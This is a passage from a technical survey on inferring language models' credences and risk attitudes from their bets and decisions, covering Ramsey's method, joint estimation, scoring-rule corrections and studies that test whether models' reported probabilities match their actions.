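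If the observer instead builds the scale from Bob's own bets on N, the result is more deceptive. Bob finds a sure 10 cents as good as a bet on N for a dollar, so the observer puts 10 cents at 0.5, although its utility is really 0.1. The formula then gives the correct credence of 0.5 for the coin, because the distortion in the scale cancels the same distortion in the bet. For other credences, the distortions need not cancel. If Bob's decision weights are a power of the probability, he will pay about 38 cents for a dollar bet on an event with a credence of 0.75. The observer's scale puts 38 cents at about 0.97, so the observer infers a credence of about 0.97.

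The observer can catch this mistake with one more bet on N, which pays either the amount whose utility is 0.75 or the amount whose utility is 0.25. An agent that maximizes expected utility must value this bet at the amount whose utility is 0.5. For the square-root agent, the bet pays 56.25 or 6.25 coins, and the agent values it at 25 coins, as required. For Bob, the bet pays 19 cents or 1 cent. He should value it at 10 cents, but he would pay only 2.8 cents.

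Neth keeps the part of Ramsey's method that still works for agents like Bob. If Bob doesn't care whether he wins the prize when N happens or when it doesn't, his credence in each is one half, because probability weighting doesn't affect comparisons between bets with the same prize. The same reasoning applies to any number of events. If exactly one of ten events will happen and Bob's choices show that he doesn't care which one wins him the prize, the events form a fair lottery for him, with a credence of 0.1 in each and 0.3 that one of any given three will happen.

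As the section on probability weighting described, bets on such a lottery reveal the risk function, which the observer can then invert. Neth's other method needs neither the risk function nor the utility function. It amounts to measuring a matching probability, except that the agent's choices establish the tickets' chances, so the prompt doesn't have to state them.

For the first route, Neth assumes that the observer already knows the utility function, but notes that it is possible to measure it for these agents as well. The solution is to use only bets in which the better payoff always falls on the same side. For example, Bob is indifferent between the two bets in each row:

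| Bet A: if N is true / false | Bet B: if N is true / false | Value to Bob of either bet |
|---|---|---|
| 19 cents / nothing | 10 cents / 1 cent | 1.9 cents |
| 28 cents / nothing | 19 cents / 1 cent | 2.8 cents |

In both rows, the higher payoff when N is true makes up for losing the same one cent when N is false. The weight Bob gives to N cancels out, so going from 10 to 19 cents must be worth as much to him as going from 19 to 28, which is what linear utility implies.

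Neth concedes that the method gives an observer no way to find a fair lottery, and that measuring the whole risk function would take infinitely many steps. In practice, a few points on a smooth curve may be enough.

### Running it on a language model

No study appears to have run Ramsey's full procedure on a language model, from finding a neutral event to measuring credence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) derives utilities from models' preferences between outcomes and states the condition under which a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes. However, it does not use bets on a neutral event to build the utility scale.

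*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reverses Ramsey's order by taking the model's reported confidence as given and inferring its utilities. It offered models sequences of nine contracts, each of which gained or lost one unit. A rational agent is indifferent to a contract when its confidence of success equals the threshold at which it would accept. If the agent looks only one contract ahead, has wealth w and has a threshold of p, then

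u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the next unit is worth two thirds as much as the last one. The study found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their reported confidence. But if a model acts on a different credence from the one it reports, some of the difference can show up in the fitted utilities, so this approach can't determine the credence.

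To run Ramsey's own procedure, a researcher first needs a neutral event. A coin that the prompt calls fair can serve, but the stated 50% chance may lead a reasoning model to calculate expected values. It is therefore better to also use events whose chances the prompt leaves out, such as whether an undisclosed serial number is even, or whether a coin with an unknown bias lands heads. The thousandth digit of pi is less suitable because the model may know it. The researcher can then test Bradley's condition that the choice of neutral event makes no difference by comparing the scales that two or three events produce.

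For each candidate event, the researcher then offers the model a choice between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, with the options in both orders. Suppose the model bets on "even" in 70% of runs when that option comes first and in 30% when it comes second. The position bias cancels out, and the model is indifferent between the two bets. If it bets on "even" 70% of the time in both orders, it either assigns a higher probability to an even number or favors the word "even", and the event is unsuitable.

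An even split may also mean that the model is ignoring the options. Adding five coins to the prize on one side can reveal this. A model that wants coins and was indifferent before should now usually choose the side with the extra coins. If it still splits its choices evenly, it may be answering at random, or it may have no settled preference between the options. Neth compares the second case to a person choosing between careers as a doctor and a rock star, who may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good.

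For the sure amounts on the scale, the researcher should look for the point where the model switches rather than rely on its answers at an exact tie, because a model may have a rule for ties. Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5 nano took gambles worth more than the sure amount at least 98% of the time, and gambles worth less at most 0.5% of the time. When the two were worth the same, it took the gamble between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment and the format.

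The procedure takes many more choices than finding a matching probability. A binary search needs 28 comparisons to find all five amounts in the utility table to the nearest coin, and 7 more each for the bets on E and on its opposite. Running every comparison 50 times in each order requires 4,200 answers, not counting the tests for a neutral event. The researcher can reuse the scale for other events, but each event still needs as many comparisons as a matching probability. Ramsey's method is therefore mainly useful to someone who also wants to know the model's utilities, or who doubts that the model treats stated and unstated chances alike.

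Errors along the scale carry over to the credence, because each point depends on earlier ones. If the researcher puts the first midpoint at 26 coins instead of 25 and makes no other error, the measured credence is 0.69 instead of 0.70. A consistent lean toward the sure option distorts the credence more. If the model switches two coins too early in every bet, including the one on E, the measured credence is 0.73.

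Measuring credence in rare events requires a finer scale. For the square-root agent, a certainty equivalent that rounds to 1 coin when the prize is 100 coins could reflect any credence from about 0.07 to 0.12. A prize of 10,000 points solves this rounding problem, as long as the model responds to small differences in points.

### Whether the numbers describe real beliefs

Ramsey's method relies on a representation theorem, a proof that any agent whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility with some credences and utilities. The theorem does not prove that the agent actually has those credences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that a different description can fit the same choices. If we multiply every credence by 9 and add 1, then 0.7 becomes 7.3 and 0.3 becomes 3.7. These numbers add up to 11, so they are not probabilities. But an agent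 that subtracts 1 from each before using it to weight a utility makes the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility with the original credences. An observer's claim that the agent has probabilistic credences therefore depends partly on the rule of choice the observer assumes.

One reply is to accept this and treat credence as a way of describing preferences. The "acts as if" definition of credence used here is close to that view. Both of Zynda's descriptions predict the same choices, so an observer who only wants to predict behavior can use the simpler one. Ramsey's view also moved away from psychology. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

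Neth suggests a middle position, in which the agent really finds some events more likely than others, but the numbers are only a convenient representation of that ranking. Zynda's transformation changes every number but preserves the ranking. On this view, the agent really finds E more likely than winning a lottery with 69 of the 100 tickets and less likely than winning with 71, and "0.7" is shorthand for many such comparisons.

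Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected in 2007 to any account that defines credence in terms of preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who believes the mountain across the valley is Everest but is indifferent among all things, and so has no preferences. If such a monk is possible, credences can exist without preferences.

Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, accepts that preferences do not always determine credences. Some agents that care about outcomes still have too few preferences to single out one set of beliefs, so ruling out the monk would not remove the problem. But Elliott argues that the objection does not apply to Ramsey, who described beliefs as causes of preferences and offered his method only for agents with rich enough preferences. For other agents, an observer can use other evidence. David Lewis proposed choosing the interpretation that makes the agent's beliefs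 reasonable given what it has learned. Neth similarly holds that an agent needs at least one preference for its credences to be measured, but not to have credences.

Ramsey's first step would mislead a researcher if the language model, like the monk, didn't care about coins. The model would be as indifferent to swapping the prizes on a near-certain event as on a coin flip, so every event would seem to have a credence of one half. The researcher therefore has to confirm that the model prefers 100 coins to nothing before looking for a neutral event.

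## Estimating risk attitude and credence together

A researcher who states some chances in the prompt can use a shorter method than Ramsey's that relies on two sets of choices. From the model's choices among gambles with stated chances, the researcher can estimate how it values payoffs. Given that estimate, the researcher can infer the model's credence in the event of interest from its choices among bets on that event. A statistical program can fit both sets at once, so that uncertainty about the risk attitude carries over into the estimate of the credence.

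### Working an adjustment

Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure 31.5 coins and an even chance of 100 coins, and between a sure 45 coins and a bet that pays 100 coins if event E happens. With a power utility function with exponent σ and no probability weighting, the first answer gives σ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.315 = 0.6. The second then gives a credence in E of 0.45^0.6, or 0.62, well above the unadjusted betting probability of 0.45.

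The table shows how the result depends on σ for the bet worth 45 coins and for a bet on a rarer event that the model values at 3 coins.

| σ | Value of an even chance of 100 | Credence if the bet is worth 45 | Credence if the bet is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 31.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 37 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

Every row fits the bets on E equally well, and only the known-chance gamble picks out one of them. If a coarse price list only narrows the value of the even chance to between 25 and 37 coins, the model's credence in E could be anything from 0.57 to 0.67. Credence in the rare event is harder to estimate in relative terms, because the same range of σ puts it anywhere from 0.09 to 0.17, a factor of about two.

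A single known-chance gamble is also not enough if the model might weight probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function at γ = 0.61, an even chance has a weight of 0.42. The value of 31.5 coins then implies a σ of 0.75, and the bet worth 45 coins implies a credence of 0.72 instead of 0.62. To distinguish probability weighting from utility curvature, the researcher therefore needs gambles at several stated chances, including some that pay a consolation prize.

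### Fitting both sets at once

The fit needs a rule for how likely each choice is. With the noise on the certainty equivalent C, and μ as the amount of noise, a simple rule is

P(bet chosen over a sure s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − s)/μ)).

For a gamble with a stated chance k of winning X, C is k^(1/σ)·X. For a bet on E it is p^(1/σ)·X, where p is the unknown credence. The program then looks for the values of σ, μ and p that make all the observed choices most likely, by maximizing

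ln L(σ, μ, p) = Σ ln P(known-chance choices | σ, μ) + Σ ln P(bets on E | σ, μ, p).

Only the second sum contains p, and p and σ appear there together as p^(1/σ), so σ has to be estimated from the first sum. Letting μ differ between the two sums is safer, because a model may answer less consistently about a real event than about a coin flip.

Estimating σ first and then treating it as exact in the second step makes the credence look more precise than it is. Suppose σ is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05, and the price of 45 coins has a standard error of 2 coins. Treating σ as exact gives the credence a standard error of 0.017 and a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.65. Including the uncertainty about σ raises the standard error to 0.030 and widens the interval to 0.56–0.68.

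### Students bet on an election

The economists Steffen Andersen, John Fountain, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström developed this approach for people. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010, journal version 2014), they tested 140 students in Florida in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with stated chances and prizes of up to $100. The students also bet on several events, including whether a Democrat would win and how large the winner's lead in the popular vote would be.

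For the bets, Andersen and colleagues used scoring rules, which pay according to the probability a person reports for an event and whether it happens. Half the students faced the quadratic rule. A student who reported q received 100 − 100(1 − q)² dollars if the event happened and 100 − 100q² dollars if it didn't. A report of 0.75 paid $93.75 or $43.75, and a report of 0.5 paid $75 either way. A risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting their true credence. A risk-averse person reports a number closer to 0.5 than their true credence, because that narrows the gap between the two payments.

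Andersen and colleagues fitted the lottery choices and the reports together, once with expected utility and once with probability weighting.

| Event | Average report | Credence under expected utility | Credence with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| The winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| The winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

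For the first and last events, the adjustments are large, and the adjusted figures differ widely between the two theories of choice. The theory with probability weighting fitted the lottery choices better. Andersen and colleagues point out that a prediction market put Barack Obama's chances at about 85% that week, which makes the unadjusted 71% look too low. But the students need not have agreed with the market, and 85% lies between the two adjusted figures, so it does not show which is better. For the 5-point lead, allowing for uncertainty about risk attitude raised the standard error of the estimated credence from 0.054 to 0.079.

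These percentages illustrate the method, but they are a weaker measure of what the students believed because they pool two rules that need different corrections. The other half of the students faced a linear rule, which paid 100q dollars if the event happened and 100(1 − q) if it didn't. Under this rule, an agent with logarithmic utility reports exactly its credence, for the same reason that it follows Kelly's betting rule, and a less risk-averse agent reports a probability further from 0.5 than its credence. Andersen and colleagues expected risk aversion to pull reports toward 0.5 under both rules, but the students were less risk-averse than an agent with logarithmic utility. Their lottery choices imply a σ of about 0.5 at $25 and 0.2 at $100, whereas logarithmic utility corresponds to a σ of 0. With a σ of 0.3, a report of 0.71 implies a credence of 0.79 under the quadratic rule but only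 0.65 under the linear one.

### Correcting a report without a theory of choice

In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) first used the quadratic rule to have people report probabilities for events with known chances, such as 0.60 or 0.75, to measure how each person's reports differed from those chances. If someone reports 0.70 when the chance is 0.75, and later reports 0.70 for an event of unknown chance, the corrected credence is 0.75. The researcher doesn't need to know whether utility curvature, probability weighting or something else caused the distortion.

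In an appendix, Offerman and colleagues also derive a formula for researchers who do know the utility function u and the weighting function w. For a report q above 0.5, with payments scaled so that the highest is 1, the credence is

p = w⁻¹( q / [q + (1 − q)·u′(1 − (1 − q)²) / u′(1 − q²)] ).

Here u′ is the marginal utility of money at each of the two payments, and w⁻¹ inverts the probability weighting. With σ = 0.6 and no weighting, a report of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of 0.75.

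Betting prices and quadratic reports can misstate an agent's credence in opposite directions. If an agent with σ = 0.6 has a credence of 0.25, it pays only 10 coins for a bet that returns 100, but it reports about 0.30 under the quadratic rule. An observer who reads both numbers as credences would think the agent is inconsistent, although one credence and one utility function explain both.

The same idea works for prices. A model with σ = 0.6 values a 60% chance of 100 coins at about 43 coins and a 70% chance at about 55. If it values the bet on E at 45, its credence lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and linear interpolation gives 0.62. This is a matching probability estimated from prices instead of direct comparisons.

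This calibration suits language models well because a researcher can easily ask the same model about dozens of known chances, but the known and unknown events must appear in the same format with the same payoffs. Andersen and colleagues' approach is more flexible. The lotteries can look quite different from the bets, and one group of people can make the lottery choices while another group from the same population makes the bets. Their approach is therefore better for reinterpreting bets that someone else has already collected, provided the model is still available for the known-chance gambles.

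Neither method can recover a credence that the report does not reflect. In Offerman and colleagues' experiment, people reported exactly 0.5 about three times as often as they should have. A person who dislikes ending up with the smaller payment may report 0.5 for a range of credences, so an observer can infer only the range.

A later comparison suggests that the correction does help. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) compared simply asking people for probabilities with five methods that paid them for their answers. Correcting scoring-rule reports for risk aversion brought the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite closer to 1. Asking without payment was as accurate as the paid methods and gave equally coherent probabilities, but the paid methods better predicted what people went on to do. The difference in prediction matters most to a researcher who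 defines credence by how an agent acts.

### The assumption behind both methods

Both methods assume that an agent treats a chance it must estimate itself the same way as a chance it has been told. Andersen and colleagues apply the weighting function from the lotteries unchanged to the bets on the election. If the agent is more cautious with chances it must estimate, the fit has no term for the extra caution, so it produces a lower estimate of the agent's credence.

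This assumption is especially doubtful for language models. If a model's near-neutral choices come from an arithmetic routine, the gambles with known chances give a σ of 1, and the joint estimate leaves every betting price unadjusted, even if the model is very cautious when the prompt states no chances.

Bets on both sides of the event provide a partial check. With a σ of 0.6 and a credence of 0.62 in E, the model should value a bet against E at about 20 coins. If it offers only 15, its implied credence in "not E" is 0.32, and the two credences add up to 0.94 instead of 1. The researcher can add a parameter for the shortfall. For example, if we assume the model shrinks the weight of both sides by the same proportion, the estimated credence in E rises to 0.66. But the check cannot detect a change of attitude that raises the implied credence in one side as much as it lowers the other.

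### Sixteen prompts about the same case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one credence can account for many different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, using data from a US health survey, and whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf. They also predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

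For each case, every model answered 16 separate prompts, reasoning before each answer. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated terms, with three wordings of the same four problems:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
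- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

A risk-neutral agent should have the same credence threshold for acting in all three. For a gain of g points against a loss of 1, that threshold is 1/(g + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19.

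They then assumed that each case has a single hidden belief z, between 0 and 1, which influences all 16 answers. The model's numerical report varies around z, and the chance that it acts, P(act), rises with z according to

ln[P(act)/(1 − P(act))] = α + β·ln[z/(1 − z)].

Each prompt has its own α and β, which together determine the threshold, the value of z at which the model acts half the time.

To test the assumption, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the strongest models reached 0.8 to 0.95. Adding a second hidden number per case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the numerical report alone had more than 90% of the predictive power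 of all the other answers combined.

These results are good evidence that strong models' reports and decisions have a common basis. They are weaker evidence that the probabilities models report equal the ones they act on. If a model always reported 60% when it acted as if the probability were 50%, its reports would still rank the cases correctly, and the fitted α would shift to compensate for the difference.

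### Why weaker models hesitated to bet

The fitted thresholds do provide information about levels. Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds for three models. Those of the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were close to the instructed values in all three wordings. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher belief to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion.

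The four sets of odds could help to distinguish loss aversion from curvature in the value function. The next table gives the threshold at which each of two imaginary agents accepts the bets, one with loss aversion and linear value, the other with curvature and no loss aversion.

| Gain for each point at risk | Risk neutral | Loss aversion only (λ = 1.5) | Curvature only (σ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
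| 2 | 33% | 43% | 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 19 | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The two agents look the same at a gain of 4 but clearly differ at a gain of 19. Loss aversion multiplies the odds the agent requires by 1.5 at every gain, which is a constant shift on the log-odds scale used in the fit, while the effect of curvature grows with the gain.

A constant shift need not come from loss aversion, though, because the fit sets z equal to the average numerical report. Suppose a model is risk neutral but exaggerates, so that the odds it reports are always 1.5 times the odds it acts on. It accepts the 4-point bet once the probability it acts on reaches 20%, at which point it reports 27%. Its fitted thresholds would exactly match those in the loss aversion column.

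The matched wordings rule out the simplest version of this explanation. If exaggerated reports were the only cause, the thresholds would be too high in all three wordings, but they were too high mainly for bets. However, when the prompt mentions a probability, a model might use the number it would report, and it might use a different credence when it bets. It might also misread the odds, or object to betting on whether a patient is ill. The prompt asked whether the model would "recommend accepting this bet", so it may have been cautious on someone else's behalf, as some models were in Mikaelson and colleagues' study.

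Known-chance bets in the same wording would help narrow down the cause of the shift, but Smolin and Wilder did not include any. A researcher could offer the model a bet that wins 4 points if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red and loses 1 point otherwise. If the model accepts only when at least 27 balls are red, its attitude to bets is enough to explain the shift. If it accepts with 21, something else is causing the shift, perhaps a dislike of unstated chances or a lower credence than the one it reports.

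GPT-5.6 Terra's results are consistent with it being risk-neutral and acting on the probabilities it reports. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model reasoned before every answer, and its bets may mostly repeat the probabilities it reported.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case can change between runs. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the rounds. A joint fit that assumes a single fixed credence treats this variation as choice noise. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for the report and the bet separately after the same round of reasoning, which usually improved Smolin and Wilder's predictions.

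### Taking the reported belief as given

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead took the probability a model reported as its credence and used its decisions to estimate its preferences. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one prompt, the model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or well, or deferred the decision.

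The preferences here are the relative losses from a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.4 for a deferral. If the model's credence that the patient is ill is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for a diagnosis of "ill" and 4p for "well". The model should therefore answer "ill" when p is above 0.6, answer "well" when p is below 0.1, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues looked for the losses that best explained each model's decisions, using a random utility model to allow for noise. The data determine only the ratios between the losses.

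Yamin and colleagues then counted how often a decision was the best one given the reported probability and a set of costs. The first column of the table uses the costs the model stated when asked, and the second uses the costs they inferred from its decisions. For the last two columns, the prompt also gave the model its own earlier probability estimate or a set of costs to use, and they inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

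| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred, given its own estimate | Inferred, given costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 100% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 74% |

How bad the models said each error was describes their decisions poorly. Every model said a missed illness was worse, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied.

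The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. In some settings a model deferred almost every time, so any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferral would score highly. For Llama, the costs it stated when given the individual case matched 60% of its decisions, and the inferred costs did barely better.

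### When the reported belief is wrong

If a model's reports differ systematically from the credences it acts on, the utilities inferred from those reports will be wrong. Suppose a model must answer "ill" or "well", and switches to "ill" at a credence of 0.2. This implies that it treats a missed illness as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the odds it reports are twice the odds it acts on, it reports 0.33 at the switching point, and the inferred ratio is only 2. The wrong ratio fits every decision as well as the right one, so a perfect consistency score would not reveal the error.

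Yamin and colleagues tested how much errors in the reports matter. Random noise that changed the reports by about 10% on average moved the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and replacing a single report with the average of five moved it by less than 2%. These checks show that random variation in the reports has little effect on the cost ratio, but they do not address a constant bias, which averaging preserves. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reports work as beliefs in the models' decisions, using conditions that the next section explains.

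A researcher cannot use the inferred utilities to correct the model's reported credence, because those utilities already depend on it. The researcher has to estimate them from decisions where the chance is known.

### Steering the costs and the probabilities

Yamin and colleagues next tried to change the models' decisions by telling them in the prompt what costs to use. The inferred ratios usually moved toward the target, but often stopped short or went past it. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama most often overshot.

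They also predicted how much each prompt should reduce the total cost of a model's mistakes. Predictions that assumed the model had fully adopted the new costs and kept its beliefs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used the costs inferred from the new decisions, but those predictions were not forecasts, since they used the decisions they were meant to explain. The higher correlation still suggests that the prompt mainly changed the costs the model acted on, and that the model had adopted the stated costs imperfectly.

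When the models were told a probability, they deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Yamin and colleagues gave each model a reference probability for each patient, estimated from patient data or from a statistical model that doctors had specified. If this had changed only the model's beliefs, the improvement should have been largest where its own estimates had done the most harm. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 only when the prediction also allowed for a change in preferences.

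The same thing happened when the probability in the prompt was the model's own earlier estimate. The model could already have worked out that number from the patient's description, yet the utilities inferred from its decisions changed substantially. This is direct evidence against the assumption that joint estimation depends on, at least for these models and this kind of decision. One reason may be that the original prompt asked whether the model could "make a decision". Answering "no" may mean that the model has too little information, and a probability in the prompt would remove that reason for answering "no" without changing how bad any mistake would be.

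A joint estimate would get the model's credence wrong here. Suppose a model answers "ill" when the prompt gives a probability above 0.6, as in the earlier example. For one patient it reports a probability of 0.75, and it answers "ill" when the prompt repeats that number, but it defers when the prompt contains only the patient's description. A researcher who assumed the same 0.6 threshold for both prompts would conclude that the model's credence was below 0.6. To avoid this, the known-chance prompts should also leave out the probability. For instance, a prompt could list 40 patients on a ward, 30 of whom have the condition, and ask about one chosen at random. The model would then have to work out the 75% itself, as it does when given a patient's description, though it may still rely more on a probability it gets by counting than on one it gets by judgment.

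## Checking reported beliefs against actions without assuming a utility function

Joint estimation requires either a theory of how the model values payoffs or trust in the belief it reports. Neither is needed to test whether the reported probability could be the belief behind the model's actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that must hold if the model acts on the probability it reports. They apply to a wide range of utility functions, even if the model chooses noisily.

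### Sufficiency and monotonicity

Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is that a patient is ill and, in a separate context, whether to treat the same patient. The researcher also knows whether the patient is ill. Let p be the reported probability and A the action, and let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is healthy.

The sufficiency condition is that once we know the report, the action tells us nothing more about the truth:

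P(θ = 1 | p, A) = P(θ = 1 | p).

The monotonicity condition is that actions shift in one direction as the report rises. If the only options are to treat or not, and treatment helps only the ill, the model should treat at least as often when it reports 70% as when it reports 60%. With more than two options, the condition applies to a weighted average. Let q_a(p) be how often the model takes action a when it reports p, and let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the extra utility of that action if the patient is ill. Then

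Σ q_a(p)·d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′)·d_a whenever p < p′.

The researcher doesn't know the values of d, so the data pass if at least one set of values, not all equal, satisfies the inequality. The frequency of a middle option, such as deferring the decision, can rise and then fall.

Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold for any agent whose choice frequencies maximize

Σ q_a·EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a given the agent's belief, and C is a strictly convex penalty that can keep the agent from always taking the best action. This class includes the softmax rule and every other random utility model. It also includes an agent that is reluctant to depart from a default policy.

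Both conditions allow for risk aversion, because the utility function can have any curvature. Prospect theory falls outside this class, but Yamin and colleagues show that sufficiency still holds. Loss aversion and probability weighting change how often an agent acts at a given belief, but they don't help it distinguish between two patients about whom it has the same belief. Monotonicity also holds when the only choice is whether to treat. If the weighting function rises with probability, a higher belief that the patient is ill gives more weight to the gain from treating an ill patient and less to the loss from treating a healthy one.

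### A pattern that risk attitude cannot explain

Imagine that a model reports 60% for 200 patients and treats half of them:

| | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Not treated | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the patients are ill. But if the model had acted on a belief of 60%, treatment would have had the same expected utility for every patient. Its utility function might have led it to treat 20 patients or 180, but about 60% of those treated would have been ill either way. This model picked out the patients who were more likely to be ill, so it must have used information that its reports left out. It might, for example, have acted on a belief of 75% for some patients and 45% for others. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 30 percentage points, which is more than four standard errors.

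A report can pass this test without being calibrated, because a model can act on a belief that is wrong. If only 40% of the patients were ill, for example, the report would still pass as long as the share was the same among the treated and the untreated.

The argument does assume that utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. A model might sincerely believe that every patient has a 60% chance of being ill, but treat children more readily because it thinks missing an illness in a child is worse. If the children are ill more often than the adults, the same table can result. Yamin and colleagues rule out such utility functions because one that can vary freely with the case would fit any behavior. Researchers should therefore compare patients for whom the stakes are the same.

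### Results on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to the models and medical problems described in the previous section, with 200 cases per problem and five repetitions of each.

To measure violations of sufficiency, they trained one statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the mean squared error on new cases. If sufficiency held, the reduction would be about zero.

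| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

In the invented table, adding the action reduces the error from 0.24 to 0.2175, or by 9.4%. With the same even split, a 4.9% reduction would correspond to a gap of about 22 percentage points between treated and untreated patients, and a 15.2% reduction to a gap of about 38. Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which seems fair for fever and diabetes but not for heart disease.

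The evidence of a violation is also uneven. In 8 of the 16 combinations of model and problem, the 95% interval for the reduction was entirely above zero. A second test, based on mutual information, found a violation in all 16, including some where the action did not improve the predictions.

Noise in the reports may explain some of the violation. Suppose a model correctly believes 50% for half of its patients and 70% for the rest, treats only the second group, and gives reports that are randomly 10 points too high or too low. Patients with a report of 60% then come from both groups, so 70% of the treated ones are ill but only 50% of the untreated, even though the model has not deliberately withheld information. Across all patients, predicting illness from both the report and the action gives about 2% less error than using the report alone. GPT-5's reports at high effort had a standard deviation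 of 0.09 between runs, so noise could account for much of its 4.9% reduction. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would show how much. Recalibrating the reports, which Yamin and colleagues tried, does not address this problem.

To test monotonicity, they sorted the reports into five groups from low to high. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the weighted average of actions clearly rose at every step. Six were consistent with no change at some step, and one, Llama on fever, showed a small fall.

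They also checked whether the models changed their reports when told in the prompt that the reports would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the change was about as large as the usual variation between runs. For Llama it was 0.22, more than twice the usual variation, so it is unclear which of its reports to test.

Newer models may do better. Smolin and Wilder, whose hidden-belief model builds on these two conditions, found average violations of sufficiency below 5% for highly capable models. However, they used their own measure and a belief inferred from all 16 answers instead of a single report.

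### Too little on the right side, or a bet on the wrong one

A model's betting can fail to match its reported beliefs in two ways. It may decline a favorable bet or stake very little, which risk aversion can explain. It may also bet on the unfavorable side, which is much harder to explain.

Which side of the bet is favorable depends on the odds as well as on p, the model's probability of Yes. If the market price of Yes is m, a winning stake of s on Yes gains s·(1 − m)/m, so the expected gain per coin staked is (p − m)/m. Betting on Yes is therefore favorable when p is above m. A model that gives Yes a 70% chance should bet on No if the price of Yes is 0.80, even though it thinks Yes is more likely.

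At a price of 0.50, both sides offer the same prizes, so no attitude to risk explains choosing the side with the lower credence. At other prices, a risk-averse utility function still can't explain a bet on the unfavorable side, because not betting would be better. Loss aversion can explain such a bet if the model has to bet. Suppose the price of Yes is 0.10, the model's credence in Yes is 0.12, and it must stake at least one coin. With linear value and λ = 2.25, a coin on Yes is worth −0.90 to the model and a coin on No is worth −0.17. It therefore bets on No, which loses less often, even though Yes is the favorable side.

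In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence that an event would happen. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100, showed it the market price and required it to bet. The prompt also told the model to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility, which determines the best stake for any given credence.

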